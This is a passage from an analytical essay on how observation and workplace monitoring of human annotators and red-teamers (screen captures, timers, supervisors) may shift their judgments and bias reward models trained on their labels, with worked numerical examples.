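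The researchers also did not assign students to the recorded group at random from the same pool. The extra half hour and the code editor would have helped anyone. Behroozi and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between the problems limit comparisons of correctness, and they were mainly interested in how well candidates communicate.

The evidence on that question is stronger. Two raters judged one-minute clips of the students' voices without knowing which condition each clip came from. They classed six of the 24 watched students as stressed overall, and none of the 24 who recorded themselves. The recorded students also spoke faster and used fewer filler words, and 12 of them checked their program against an example, compared with five of the watched students. Explaining one's thinking to a microphone seems less stressful than explaining it to a person in the room. A researcher who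 wants to hear how annotators reason could ask them to record themselves instead of joining the call, though recording is still a milder form of observation.

### Having ideas while somebody judges them

Research on creativity is also relevant, because red-teamers are most useful when they find attacks nobody has thought of before, whereas interview problems have known solutions. Teresa Amabile began this research in 1979 by asking women students to make collages, which artists then rated for creativity. Students who expected an evaluation made less creative collages than those who did not, except in a group given explicit instructions on how to make a collage the judges would consider creative. Students in that group did better when they expected an evaluation.

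The exception covers some red teaming, since developers can and do tell red-teamers what they want. But instructions can only describe kinds of originality someone has already thought of. A red-teamer given a list that includes role play, foreign languages and coded text may work through it diligently for a supervisor and produce a varied set of attacks. The most valuable attack is one that no list includes, and a red-teamer looking for it is in the same position as the students without instructions.

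Expecting to be judged can also raise or lower the number of ideas people produce. In brainstorming experiments that Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe published in 1987, people produced more ideas when they expected their individual output to be assessed than when they expected an assessment of the group's total. But people working alone produced fewer when the researchers made them apprehensive about what others would think of their ideas. Red-teamers may therefore make more attempts if a supervisor counts them and fewer if the supervisor reacts to each one, and in real sessions the same supervisor often does both.

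How strongly people feel judged also seems to matter. In 2010, Kris Byron, Shalini Khazanchi and Deborah Nazarian pooled 76 experimental studies of stress and creativity. They found that mildly evaluative conditions improved creative performance compared with no stress, while highly evaluative conditions reduced it. A log that somebody might read next week is probably mildly evaluative, and a client who watches live and pays by results is probably highly evaluative. No experiment has measured how strongly red teamers feel judged in actual sessions.

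None of these tasks gives people feedback as they work. A student making a collage can't learn from the task whether the collage is creative, whereas a red-teamer can see at once from a chatbot's reply whether an attack has made progress. This quick feedback might draw the red-teamer's attention away from the supervisor. It might also worsen the effects of being watched, since most attempts fail and the observer can see each failure. Red-teamers must also write things they would not normally say, which students making collages don't have to do.

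### A single test and months of routine

The monitoring studies and the whiteboard studies report effects on different scales. Converted to standard deviations, they look like this, with negative numbers meaning that people did worse under observation:

| Comparison | Difference in performance |
|---|---|
| Monitored and unmonitored people, core tasks (Ravid and colleagues, 2020) | +0.22 |
| Monitored and unmonitored people, all performance (Ravid and colleagues, 2020) | +0.10 |
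| Electronic monitoring and performance (Siegel and colleagues) | −0.02 |
| Watched and private whiteboard (Behroozi, Shirolkar and colleagues, 2020) | −0.57 |
| Watched whiteboard and recorded screen (Behroozi and colleagues, 2022) | −0.75 |

If scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.57 would mean that a random student from the private group outscored a random student from the watched group about 66 times in 100. That is above the range of 53 to 60 that Bond and Titus found for the typical audience experiment. Because of the file-drawer problem, the true effect of watching somebody at a whiteboard is probably smaller than 0.57, but it would be surprising if it were as small as the effect of workplace monitoring, because the two situations have little in common except that both involve being observed.

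The whiteboard students faced an unfamiliar problem, a person standing close by and a test they could fail completely. Behroozi compares the technical interview to the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard and reliable laboratory procedure for inducing stress, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience. A monitored employee, by contrast, mostly does familiar work while monitored by a program that may never report anything.

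Motivation also differs between the studies. The whiteboard students had little reason to slack off, so an observer could mainly hurt their performance. In a long, repetitive job like the coders', monitoring may keep people from cutting corners, which would offset the harm it does on difficult items. The average effect of monitoring would then be near zero even though the harm on difficult items remained.

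Surveys of monitored workers can also understate the effect of monitoring, because the employees who mind it most may have left. Experiments avoid this problem, but they are often too brief to show much about a job. Siegel and colleagues give the example of undergraduates who put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. They concluded from their meta-analysis that laboratory studies probably underestimate how strongly monitoring is related to satisfaction, stress and performance in real workplaces.

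### Whether people get used to it

If the harm fades after a few sessions, a developer could run some practice sessions and ignore the first batch of labels. The evidence on whether it fades comes from outside annotation and suggests that people differ a good deal.

In 1995 Clemens Kirschbaum and colleagues put 20 men through the same speech and arithmetic test five times and measured cortisol, a stress hormone. In 13 of the men, cortisol rose only on the first day, but the other seven reacted strongly all five times. If annotators are similar, practice sessions would settle most of a team and leave a substantial minority as tense as before. However, the researchers did not measure whether the men who stayed tense also made more mistakes.

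Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr did measure performance, in a 2001 study of golf putting. Some novices practised in front of a video camera and were told that golf professionals would study the film. When the researchers later raised the stakes, these novices putted at least as well as before, while those who had practised without a camera got worse. Practice under observation seems to have protected them. But people can learn to putt without thinking, which they can't do when reading two unfamiliar medical answers.

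Practice at a task may also protect annotators from the effects of being watched, even if they never get used to the observer. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) describe an earlier experiment in which pressure made people less accurate on arithmetic problems that required them to hold intermediate steps in mind. Pressure did not reduce accuracy on problems they had practised so often that they could recall the answer. On this evidence, an annotator's hundredth comparison of two lasagne recipes should be fairly safe from the effects of a supervisor's presence. Practice should protect red-teamers less when their task is to find new attacks rather than repeat routine ones.

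Familiarity can change attitudes faster than it changes performance. After a single session, 68% of Rubenstein's computer-monitored students said they preferred computer monitoring, compared with 22% of those who had worked unobserved. People may prefer whichever condition they have just experienced, since most of the unobserved students also preferred their own. Asking annotators whether they still notice the observer is therefore a poor way to find out whether the observer still affects their labels.

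The benefits of observation might also wear off. Taplin and Reid's announced checks still worked the second time, but an annotator whose screen has been recorded for six months without any comment may conclude that nobody is checking.

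## How annotators and red teamers are watched in practice

Most of the annotators in recent press reports work remotely, and software monitors them far more often than people do. Journalists, privacy groups and the platforms themselves have described time trackers, screenshots and later reviews in some detail, but they say little about supervisors who watch annotators live. Red teaming varies more. Some red teamers work alone at home, while others work in a room with colleagues or on a video call with researchers.

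### Screenshots and trackers

Outlier is a platform where freelancers write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct model output for the American company Scale AI. For the Guardian article *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (2026), Aisha Down spoke to ten people in Britain, the United States and Australia who had worked for Outlier. All ten said the company constantly monitored them through Hubstaff, a program that could take screenshots of the websites they visited while working. A source at Scale AI said the company used Hubstaff to pay people accurately, not to "actively monitor" them. A company spokesperson's official statement praised flexible work and transparent pay but did not mention Hubstaff.

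The workers and the company could both be right. If a program might take a screenshot at any moment, annotators have reason to feel watched even if nobody ever looks at the screenshots. An audience effect depends on what annotators believe, so the company's reply doesn't rule one out. But believing they are watched may not change their work much. Taplin and Reid's coders knew that an experimenter would later check a fifth of their sheets, and this made no clear difference to their accuracy.

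Those coders faced no stated penalty, whereas Outlier's annotators do. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, describes a notice that Outlier dated August 19, 2026, four months after the Guardian's report. On monitored projects, a tool captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. Scale AI deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and can keep video for 90 days. Automated detections can lead the company to suspend an account or withhold payment, in severe cases after a single capture. The tool does not record the webcam or microphone. (The notice and the Guardian's sources may be describing different software.)

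A ten-minute comparison would produce about ten captures. These can show whether an annotator had the task open, but very little about whether the annotator chose the better answer. This monitoring therefore gives annotators a stronger reason to look busy than to judge well.

Monitoring might even discourage good judgment. Suppose the annotator with the two ibuprofen answers wants to look up the drugs in another browser tab. Outlier's notice warns that captures can include other tabs, and the annotator can't be sure how an automated system will classify a medical website, so staying on the task page is safer. On Harkins's mere-effort account, being checked helps people who can find out the right answer, so an annotator who avoids looking things up loses that benefit. Nobody has reported annotators doing this, but they could lose earnings if the platform flags them. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI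 Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker who had earned $20 to $30 when the platform suspended the account for an alleged policy breach and paid nothing.

Scale AI says it monitors work to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay accurately. But these reasons may not reassure an annotator who could lose a week's pay over one screenshot.

Annotators may also have observers they do not know about. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria (noyb, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). The complaints concern advertising and analytics trackers, repeated biometric identity checks and unanswered requests for personal data (Rijo, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026). Popular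 AI, citing Reuters, adds that researchers found up to 19 trackers, and activity records from which someone could reconstruct a replay of a work session. Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and says it discloses its practices and workers agree to them. By early November, no regulator had established wrongdoing.

Annotators can't feel watched by a tracker they don't know about, but they can start to feel watched when they see news coverage of it. In Reid and DeMaster's pilot study, coders who heard about hidden checks in a lecture became more accurate that afternoon, but their accuracy fell again the next day. Any response by Outlier's workers to the complaints may have been just as brief.

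GIZ (2026), Germany's international development agency, reports that systems monitor data workers' keystrokes, errors and productivity in real time across South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. A system that counts errors gives annotators more reason to worry about their judgment than one that takes screenshots. But counting errors requires a standard for correct answers, which many preference comparisons don't have.

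### Working against a clock

Timers are an older form of monitoring. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* cites workers in Venezuela and Colombia who reported strict timers that often left no time for a bathroom break. If a worker ran out of time, the platform offered the task to another worker. Privacy International points out that people need different amounts of time to decide awkward cases, such as whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as clothing.

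Raters of chatbot answers face time limits too. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's account of a woman who rated the output of Google's AI products for a contractor, GlobalLogic. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and said the pressure led to anxiety and panic attacks. It is unclear from her account how much of this came from the time limit and how much from the content, which included material she had not expected to moderate.

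An annotator who is monitored and short of time may be like the people in the Stroop experiments who had only a second to answer, eager to do well but without time to correct a first impression. The comparison is loose, because ten minutes is plenty of time to compare two short answers about lasagne but may be far too little for two legal memos.

Time pressure can also lead people to rely on a chatbot's judgment instead of their own. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes Brazilians who checked facts for Meta through the platform Appen. They had to classify 40 posts an hour on subjects as complex as politics and a flood disaster, and they often asked ChatGPT for help. A screenshot would show ChatGPT open in a browser tab but not on a phone. If monitoring led these workers to use their phones instead, screenshots would show less ChatGPT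 use, but the developer would still receive a chatbot's opinions labelled as human ones.

### Reviewers and supervisors

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former journalist who uses the pseudonym Katya. She applied to Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. An AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her on camera, and the job offer required her to install monitoring software. She then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, along with an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made it ideal.

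Each of Katya's tasks took hours, and the finished work then went to a reviewer further along the production line. This reviewer, whom she never met, was her main audience and would not see how she had produced the work. She liked the job, but a supervisor announced in the channel that the client had cancelled the project.

Nobody told Katya whose AI she was training, and managers spoke only of "the client." Dias found the same secrecy on other platforms, where projects often carry nicknames and workers have to sign confidentiality agreements. There are good reasons to object to this secrecy, but it may make annotators less likely to drift towards a developer's opinion, because they don't know who the developer is. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who didn't know their audience's views also thought in more complex ways.

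The protection is only partial, because guidelines and reviewers' corrections teach annotators what the client likes even if nobody mentions its name. Annotators also guess who the client is. Some of the Outlier workers who spoke to the Guardian thought they might be training a new Meta model. An annotator who guesses wrongly could even skew the labels towards the wishes of a company other than the client.

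Hidden test items are difficult to document because they work only if annotators don't recognise them. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a report on American data workers, lists unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' problems. Annotators who don't know how the company scores them can still worry about their scores, and may choose the answer they imagine a reviewer wants. On a hard item, that is probably the one that looks more thorough.

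Live supervision seems unusual in routine annotation, and cost is the obvious reason. According to noyb, Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, and no company could afford to have somebody sit with more than a few of them. Live observers are more plausible during onboarding calls, in small projects with expensive experts, or in academic studies. The whiteboard experiments, in which somebody stood nearby, are therefore a poor model of most annotation, though they may be a fair model of some red teaming.

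### Difficult comparisons that still need people

Developers can let software compare answers when it can check them. As 凤凰网 explains, a program can test whether code runs, so a model can learn programming by trial and error. There is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who describe in detail what good work in their field looks like. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

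Other comparisons need specialist knowledge. *New Report by AFP* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a news agency's report from October 2025 that, as chatbots improve, more specialised people are needed to judge their answers in mathematics, chemistry and less common languages. Mathematics may already need these judges less, since software can verify a formal proof without human judgment. Privacy International cites doctors who label medical data and lawyers who label legal answers.

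Some harms are also easier to recognise from experience. Kim and colleagues cite research in which members of a group stereotyped in a conversation rated it as more harmful than outsiders did. It isn't obvious how large that difference should be. A developer has to decide whose judgment counts, and then whether the conditions of the session changed that judgment.

Developers thus tend to leave people the comparisons in which a right answer is hard to verify or doesn't exist. On the mere-effort account, being evaluated is least likely to help with these comparisons. But the prediction also depends on the annotator's expertise. A pharmacist would find the ibuprofen comparison easy, so by Zajonc's rule a supervisor should make the pharmacist slightly better at it, but could make a layperson worse.

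Much therefore depends on how well companies match people to items. After her first project collapsed, Katya assessed a chatbot's tone and how well it followed instructions. Many of the conversations seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. She joined the onboarding call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after the contract stage, and worked until she had to sleep. Even someone with a graduate degree and a career in writing may be new to this task and tired while doing it.

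With lists of criteria, an observer could also distort feedback earlier, when the criteria are written. Suppose a lawyer knows that a reviewer likes long answers with many citations, and writes criteria to match. Anyone who later grades answers with that list will favour citations, even if they work in private and don't know the reviewer exists.

### Who is present at a red-teaming session

The 324 crowdworkers in Anthropic's early study probably worked alone, but researchers kept every conversation. Company red-teamers have colleagues and managers. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, some inside technology companies and others at independent firms, at universities or on government projects. Kim and colleagues' participants were on a video call with researchers.

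Public events add an audience of peers. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, more than 2,200 people took turns at laptops to attack language models in 50-minute sessions. That October, the Royal Society (Britain's science academy) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought together 40 postgraduate students in health and climate science to test whether language models would produce scientific disinformation.

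| Format | Example | Who may be watching | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone and remote | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Probably nobody live, but researchers keep the log | About 120 attempts per person |
| Company team | Some of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed | Colleagues and managers | The target may be the employer's own product |
| Session with researchers | Kim and colleagues | Researchers on a video call, and a recording | About four attempts per person, on stereotypes about themselves |
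| Public event | DEF CON, the Royal Society exercise | Organisers and other participants | One occasion, among people who chose to come |

Comparing success rates across these rows does not isolate the effect of observers, because the participants also had different amounts of practice. Anthropic's crowdworkers each made 30 times as many attempts as the South Korean participants. By the hundredth attempt, a crowdworker has a stock of attacks that usually work, while someone on a second attempt may not know how to begin. Under Zajonc's rule, an observer would raise the crowdworker's success rate and lower the newcomer's.

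The audiences also want different things. Other participants at a hacker convention will presumably admire a successful attack, but a colleague who has to launch the product soon may not. Observers' opinions could therefore draw red teamers towards dramatic failures at public events and towards minor, easily repaired ones inside companies.

Ren and colleagues give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. They review research on how organisations treat people who raise ethical problems with AI, and find that doing so can become a personal liability, particularly for workers from marginalised backgrounds. Companies also have a strong incentive not to publish red-teaming results, which could damage their reputation. In the interviews, red-teamers described organisational resistance and inertia that made their work less effective, and the researchers found that organisations marginalised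 vulnerable red-teamers.

The interviewees were on average 26 years old, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Newcomers usually care what their colleagues think of them. But the study covers organisations, not the conditions of individual sessions. Red-teamers could feel this pressure just as strongly when they work alone, because the same managers will read the report, and in that case sending the observer out of the room would change very little.

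### Stress and attacks that nobody tries

Red-teamers have described the work as stressful, though it isn't clear how much of the stress comes from being watched. Kim and colleagues measured participants' mood, self-esteem and feelings about their group before and after the session. Participants felt stressed and had negative thoughts about their identity as graduates of regional universities. They also left with a stronger sense of agency, because they saw themselves as protecting others from harmful AI.

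All 20 participants did this in front of researchers, so their stress may have come from being watched, from reading insults about people like themselves or from doing an unfamiliar task. Being watched may also have added to their sense of agency. A person who finds a prejudice in a chatbot while two researchers watch attentively may feel more useful than one who finds it alone. If observers had both effects, removing them would spare participants some stress but also take away some of the satisfaction.

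Of the 117 people who expressed interest, the researchers excluded seven with symptoms such as sleep disturbance or hypervigilance, in case the session brought back a trauma. This was sensible, but it may have removed some of the people an observer would have affected most, so a commercial project that skips this screening could see larger effects.

Kim and colleagues mention earlier research in which red-teamers felt that the exercise was a test of them, although their task was to evaluate the AI. If a chatbot's refusals can make a red-teamer feel judged, then working alone does not remove evaluation apprehension, and comparing watched and unwatched sessions will understate the total effect of feeling judged.

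A session log doesn't record the attacks people thought of but never typed. The closest evidence of such holding back comes from a different task. Several Outlier workers told the Guardian that they had to collect photographs from strangers' social media accounts. One felt uneasy and tried to use only pictures of celebrities and public figures. Another never submitted pictures of friends or family. The client would have received photographs that met the instructions, with no indication that the workers had avoided part of the task.

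These workers acted from conscience, not embarrassment, even though they believed software was watching their screens. Still, their example shows how easily a worker can leave a gap in a dataset with no record of it. A red teamer who would rather not type a sexual or racist request in front of a colleague could create a similar gap by picking another topic. The worry is reasonable because survey respondents held back more from a human interviewer than from a web form, but nobody has counted such omissions in red teaming.

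### Judgments that change without an observer

An observer can shift a label more easily if the annotator's judgment is already unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm, which suggests that judgments are often unstable.

Verdicts that flip so easily must rest on narrow majorities. If five people split three to two on whether a reply is harmful, the verdict reverses when one person in the majority changes sides, whereas a unanimous verdict would survive two such changes. An observer who had a small effect on each annotator could therefore reverse many close verdicts while barely changing the average rating.

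The result suggests that many harm verdicts are close enough that a distortion of any kind could change them. The 18.6% figure does not estimate the effect of observers or show that they caused any of the inconsistency, because it comes from removing annotators rather than from changing how the same annotators vote.

Keeping only consistent annotators could backfire if some of them worked under observation. On Zajonc's theory, people rely more on habit when they are watched, so watched annotators should give the same answer more reliably. An annotator who picks the longer reply every time, for example, will easily pass a consistency test. A developer who applied this filter to a mix of watched and unwatched sessions might keep too many of the watched ones and mistake a strengthened habit for a settled preference.

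Beck and colleagues reported in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024) that annotators' judgments also change with the order in which they see items. This happens during ordinary work and can easily look like an audience effect. Suppose annotators flag 30% of replies as harmful in their first hour and 25% in their second, because they get used to the material. If a supervisor always joins for the first hour, as supervisors of new staff often do, annotators will flag more replies when watched, even if the supervisor's presence has no effect.

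Experience within a session creates the same problem in red teaming. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants did much better after their first success. A facilitator who helps people get started and then leaves would see more failed attempts than someone who joined later, and might conclude that red teamers do better alone.

### The missing record of who was watching

The simplest way to look for audience effects would be to compare existing labels from watched and unwatched annotators, but few datasets record whether anyone was watching. A dataset may include an annotator's age, country and answer to each item, but not the fact that a program photographed the screen every minute or that a researcher was on the call.

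Outsiders have trouble finding the missing information. Dias writes that large technology companies usually don't disclose which data-work firms they use, and that training materials are confidential. One of Appen's terms of use bars workers from discussing confidential information in outside groups. To investigate the Brazilian fact-checking work, Dias had to contact workers directly and join the groups where they help each other. The Dutch nonprofit SOMO had to piece together a map of at least 30 platforms that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

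According to Popular AI, noyb alleges that four Outlier contributors asked Scale AI for their personal data and got no answer. Scale AI disputes the complaints as a whole. If the allegation is right, these workers would not know which of their sessions the company had recorded or whether anyone had watched the recordings.

Most of what the public knows about monitoring comes from workers who were willing to talk to a journalist, a union or a privacy group, and who are more likely than others to have a grievance. Their accounts of the software can still be accurate, and Outlier's own notice confirms that it takes regular screen captures on some projects. But the Guardian's ten interviews cannot show what share of annotators work under such software or how many of them mind it. Most of the ten were still accepting assignments, so people who had left because of the monitoring may also be missing.

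Some Outlier projects require screen monitoring and others don't, so Scale AI could compare the labels from both kinds. The result would be hard to interpret because workers who refuse monitoring can stay on the platform and take unmonitored projects. The two groups of workers may therefore differ in ways other than whether they were monitored.

Suppose careful annotators get 85% of test items right and careless ones 75%, whether or not anyone monitors them. If careless annotators avoid monitored projects, those projects might have 70% careful workers and unmonitored ones 40%. Average accuracy would then be 82% with monitoring and 79% without it, even though monitoring had not changed anyone's work. The two kinds of project may also differ in pay, subject and difficulty. For example, a bank that requires screen recording for confidentiality probably assigns different tasks from a project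 that doesn't need it.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Some people refuse screen recording because they are careful, for example because they handle other clients' confidential documents on the same computer. If enough of them moved to unmonitored projects, monitored work would look worse than it should, and a real benefit of monitoring might not appear in the figures.

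## When watched labels would bias a trained model

A developer who solved this selection problem might find that annotators make more mistakes on hard comparisons when watched, but those mistakes would not necessarily make the trained model worse. Training uses the labels to estimate how much each feature of an answer is worth, and two sets of labels with different error rates can produce the same estimates. An observer biases the model by leading annotators to give some features more weight relative to others.

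### An audience effect that leaves rankings alone

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. In each of two pairs, the better answer is plainly worded and the worse one has an attractive surface cue, a confident tone. Annotators respond to both quality and tone, so that

log-odds of choosing the better answer = quality gap − 0.8

Log-odds here are the logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses the better answer. They are zero when annotators split evenly and positive when most choose the better answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they equal the difference between the two answers' scores. The easy pair has a quality gap of 3, which gives log-odds of 2.2 and an accuracy of 90%. The hard pair has a gap of 0.5, which gives log-odds of −0.3 and an accuracy of 43%.

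Now suppose that observation multiplies all log-odds by 1.5. Accuracy rises to 96% on the easy pair and falls to 39% on the hard one. This single change produces the classic audience effect because it strengthens whatever annotators were already inclined to do, as Zajonc's theory predicts.

The reward model would rank answers in the same order with or without an observer. Without one, a confident tone makes up for 0.8 points of quality. With one, each point of quality counts for 1.5 and the tone for 1.2, so the tone still makes up for 0.8 points. In both cases, the reward model would score the wrong answer in the hard pair higher.

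The drop in accuracy also depends on which answer has the cue. If the better answer in a hard pair is the confident one, the log-odds are 1.3, and observation raises accuracy from 79% to 88%. If the cue favours the better answer in half of the hard pairs, observation would raise accuracy on them slightly, from 61% to 63%. A developer who tests annotators mainly on trick questions would therefore see more harm from observers than one who tests them on ordinary hard questions.

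An observer can produce a similar pattern just by stopping people from clicking at random. *How Humans Help LLMs* models a careless label as a coin flip and cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. If a fifth of the labels in the example were coin flips, accuracy would be 82% on the easy pair and 44% on the hard one. Eliminating the coin flips would raise accuracy on the easy pair to 90% but lower it on the hard pair to 43%, because people who aren't guessing get the hard pair right less than half the time. The majority label would stay the same in both pairs.

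### When the balance changes

Observation could instead make annotators less sensitive to quality and more sensitive to tone. Suppose the weight on quality falls from 1 to 0.8 and the weight on tone rises from 0.8 to 1. The table compares this case with the others, including one where both weights rise to 1.5.

| Condition | Weight on quality | Weight on cue | Accuracy, easy pair | Accuracy, hard pair | Quality lead needed to outweigh the cue |
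|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwatched | 1.0 | 0.8 | 90% | 43% | 0.80 |
| Watched, everything multiplied by 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 96% | 39% | 0.80 |
| Watched, both weights 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 32% | 1.00 |
| Watched, less quality and more cue | 0.8 | 1.0 | 80% | 35% | 1.25 |

In the last row, a plain answer needs a quality lead of 1.25 points to beat a confident one. A plain answer with a one-point lead would win 55% of comparisons without an observer but only 45% with one. The reward model would then give the worse answer a higher score, and training would push the language model towards such answers.

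If accuracy rises on easy items and falls on hard ones, a developer can't tell from that pattern which kind of change has occurred. It appears both when everything is multiplied by 1.5, which leaves rankings unchanged, and when both weights rise to 1.5, which changes some rankings. In the last row, accuracy falls on both pairs, so a developer looking for the classic audience effect would not find it in the most biased labels.

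The theories predict different effects. If an audience strengthens every habit in proportion, as in the simplest version of Zajonc's account, the balance among them stays the same. The balance would change if being watched narrowed annotators' attention, as Baron proposes, or if they drifted towards an observer's known opinion. If annotators had to justify their choices to someone whose views they didn't know, the balance might shift towards quality, and observation would then improve the trained model.

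Surveys of people's choices offer some evidence, because researchers in that field routinely separate the two kinds of change. They call the common multiplier "scale". *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains that a person's scale raises or lowers all their weights in proportion.

In *Comparing internet and face-to-face surveys as methods for eliciting preferences*, Saloniki, Malley and colleagues (2019) asked people in England to imagine needing care and to pick the best and worst features of various situations. Of these people, 500 answered with an interviewer present and 1,001 answered online. The online group's scale was 0.87 times that of the interviewed group, meaning its choices were less consistent. At first, 15 of the 30 weights compared also differed between the groups. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as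 education, five still did, where chance alone would produce one or two. The groups therefore seem to have differed more in how consistently they chose than in how much weight they gave each feature. However, the study did not randomly assign people to the groups, and the interviewers could explain the task, which may have made choices more consistent whether or not people felt watched.

A similar comparison suggests the opposite. In *Mode and Frame Matter*, Watson, Porteous and colleagues (2019) asked people how they would choose between pharmacies when they had a cold or flu, and calculated their willingness to pay for features such as friendly staff. Willingness to pay is a ratio of two weights, so multiplying both by the same number doesn't change it, but it still differed between home interviews, a postal survey and two online panels. The interviewer's presence can't fully explain this,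 because the postal survey produced the highest values and the online panels the lowest, and neither involved an interviewer. The researchers also recruited each group in the usual way for that type of survey, so the groups contained different people.

### When only some sessions are watched

If an observer watches a random half of the work and being watched multiplies everything by 1.5, little changes. In the example, accuracy would be 93% on the easy pair and 41% on the hard one, and the balance between quality and tone would be almost the same.

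But developers seldom choose at random which sessions to watch. A supervisor is more likely to join when the material is new or difficult, and in that case even a pure change of scale can alter the rankings. Suppose that in the unwatched sessions annotators compare answers that differ by one point of quality and have the same tone, and their log-odds of preferring the better answer are 1.0. In the watched sessions they compare answers that differ only in tone. Their log-odds of preferring the confident answer would be 0.8 if unwatched, but watching multiplies them by 1.5, to 1.2. A reward model trained on all these labels would give a confident tone more weight than a point of quality, the reverse of the ranking it would have learned if no session had been watched.

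That model would rank a confident answer above a plain one that is a point better. Annotators would favour the plain answer in both conditions, by 0.2 log-odds when unwatched and 0.3 when watched. The distortion comes entirely from combining watched labels for one kind of comparison with unwatched labels for another.

If observation changes the balance itself, its effect on a trained model depends on the share of watched sessions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that when annotators disagree, a sufficiently flexible Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited data ranks answers by the average share of comparisons each would win, a rule known as the Borda count. With only two answers, this is majority rule. With the weights in the last row of the table, a plain answer with a one-point lead would lose its majority once more than half of the labels came from watched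 sessions. If its lead were 0.9 points, it would lose its majority at about 26%.

Like a consistency test, some methods for combining judgments could favour watched annotators whose habits have grown stronger. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models that estimate a separate multiplier for each annotator and give less weight to votes from annotators with low multipliers.

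Labels from both conditions can at least show a difference between them. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) analysed annotators biased towards some attribute, such as length. They proved that, if shared comparisons link the annotators, the labels determine how much more biased one annotator is than another, but not the average bias. If every annotator favours long answers by half a point, the labels look exactly as they would if length really made answers half a point better.

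A developer could learn from such labels whether people give more weight to confidence when watched, but not which weight is right. If every session had an observer, the developer could not detect any effect of observation.

### Why more labels do not help

The most detailed model of how working conditions could bias labels concerns distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under sustained strain may favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. In their illustrative example, strain shifts 20% of the labels by 15 percentage points, which turns an even split into 53 to 47. To match the new split, the reward model must score the favoured answer about 0.12 points higher.

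The size of the lead also depends on the starting point. A shift from 90% to 93% would add about 0.39 points to the lead, more than three times as much as a shift from 50% to 53%.

A developer might expect a larger dataset to wash out a shift this small. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a formula for the error of an averaged judgment that shows why it wouldn't:

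mean squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here k is the number of annotators, V is the variance of one annotator's judgment, and γ is the correlation between two annotators' errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. Amin and colleagues asked people what share of a group would find each of 120 online comments toxic, and compared the estimates with ratings from members of that group. Averaging the first few people's estimates reduced the error quickly, but the error soon levelled off as more were added. People also tended to underestimate the share, and averaging cannot remove that bias.

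Annotators' errors are correlated if they work for the same firm, follow the same guidelines or have the same observer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard survey formula to show how much information this costs. If annotators work in groups of n, and the correlation within a group is ρ, then

effective number of annotators = actual number / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table below applies the formula to one comparison, with one label per annotator. The first two rows use Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's figures, and the others extend them. The random error is the typical distance, in percentage points, between the observed split and the split that unlimited data would give.

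| Annotators | How they work | Effective number | Typical random error | Shift from altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Independently | 1,000 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 5 groups of 200, ρ = 0.1 | 48 | 7.2 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 5 groups of 2,000, ρ = 0.1 | 50 | 7.1 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 50 groups of 200, ρ = 0.1 | 478 | 2.3 | 3 |

Hiring ten times as many people into the same five groups adds almost no information. Spreading them over fifty groups greatly reduces the random error, but the three-point shift is the same in every row. The values of ρ are illustrative too, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has measured it for preference annotators.

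Correlated errors also make the shift harder to notice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb under which distinguishing a 53% split from an even one takes about 2,900 independent judgments. If the judgments came in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, it would take about 61,000. Even then, the developer would have to know from another source that the split should have been even.

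A shift of three points would seldom change which of two chatbots wins a public comparison. Lee examined pairs of models with at least 200 clear verdicts on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers. In nine out of ten pairs, the winner took at least 58% of those verdicts. Closer contests may be missing, because pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. Observers are a bigger concern when the labels are used to train a model, because training can enlarge a small lead.

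### How training can enlarge a shift

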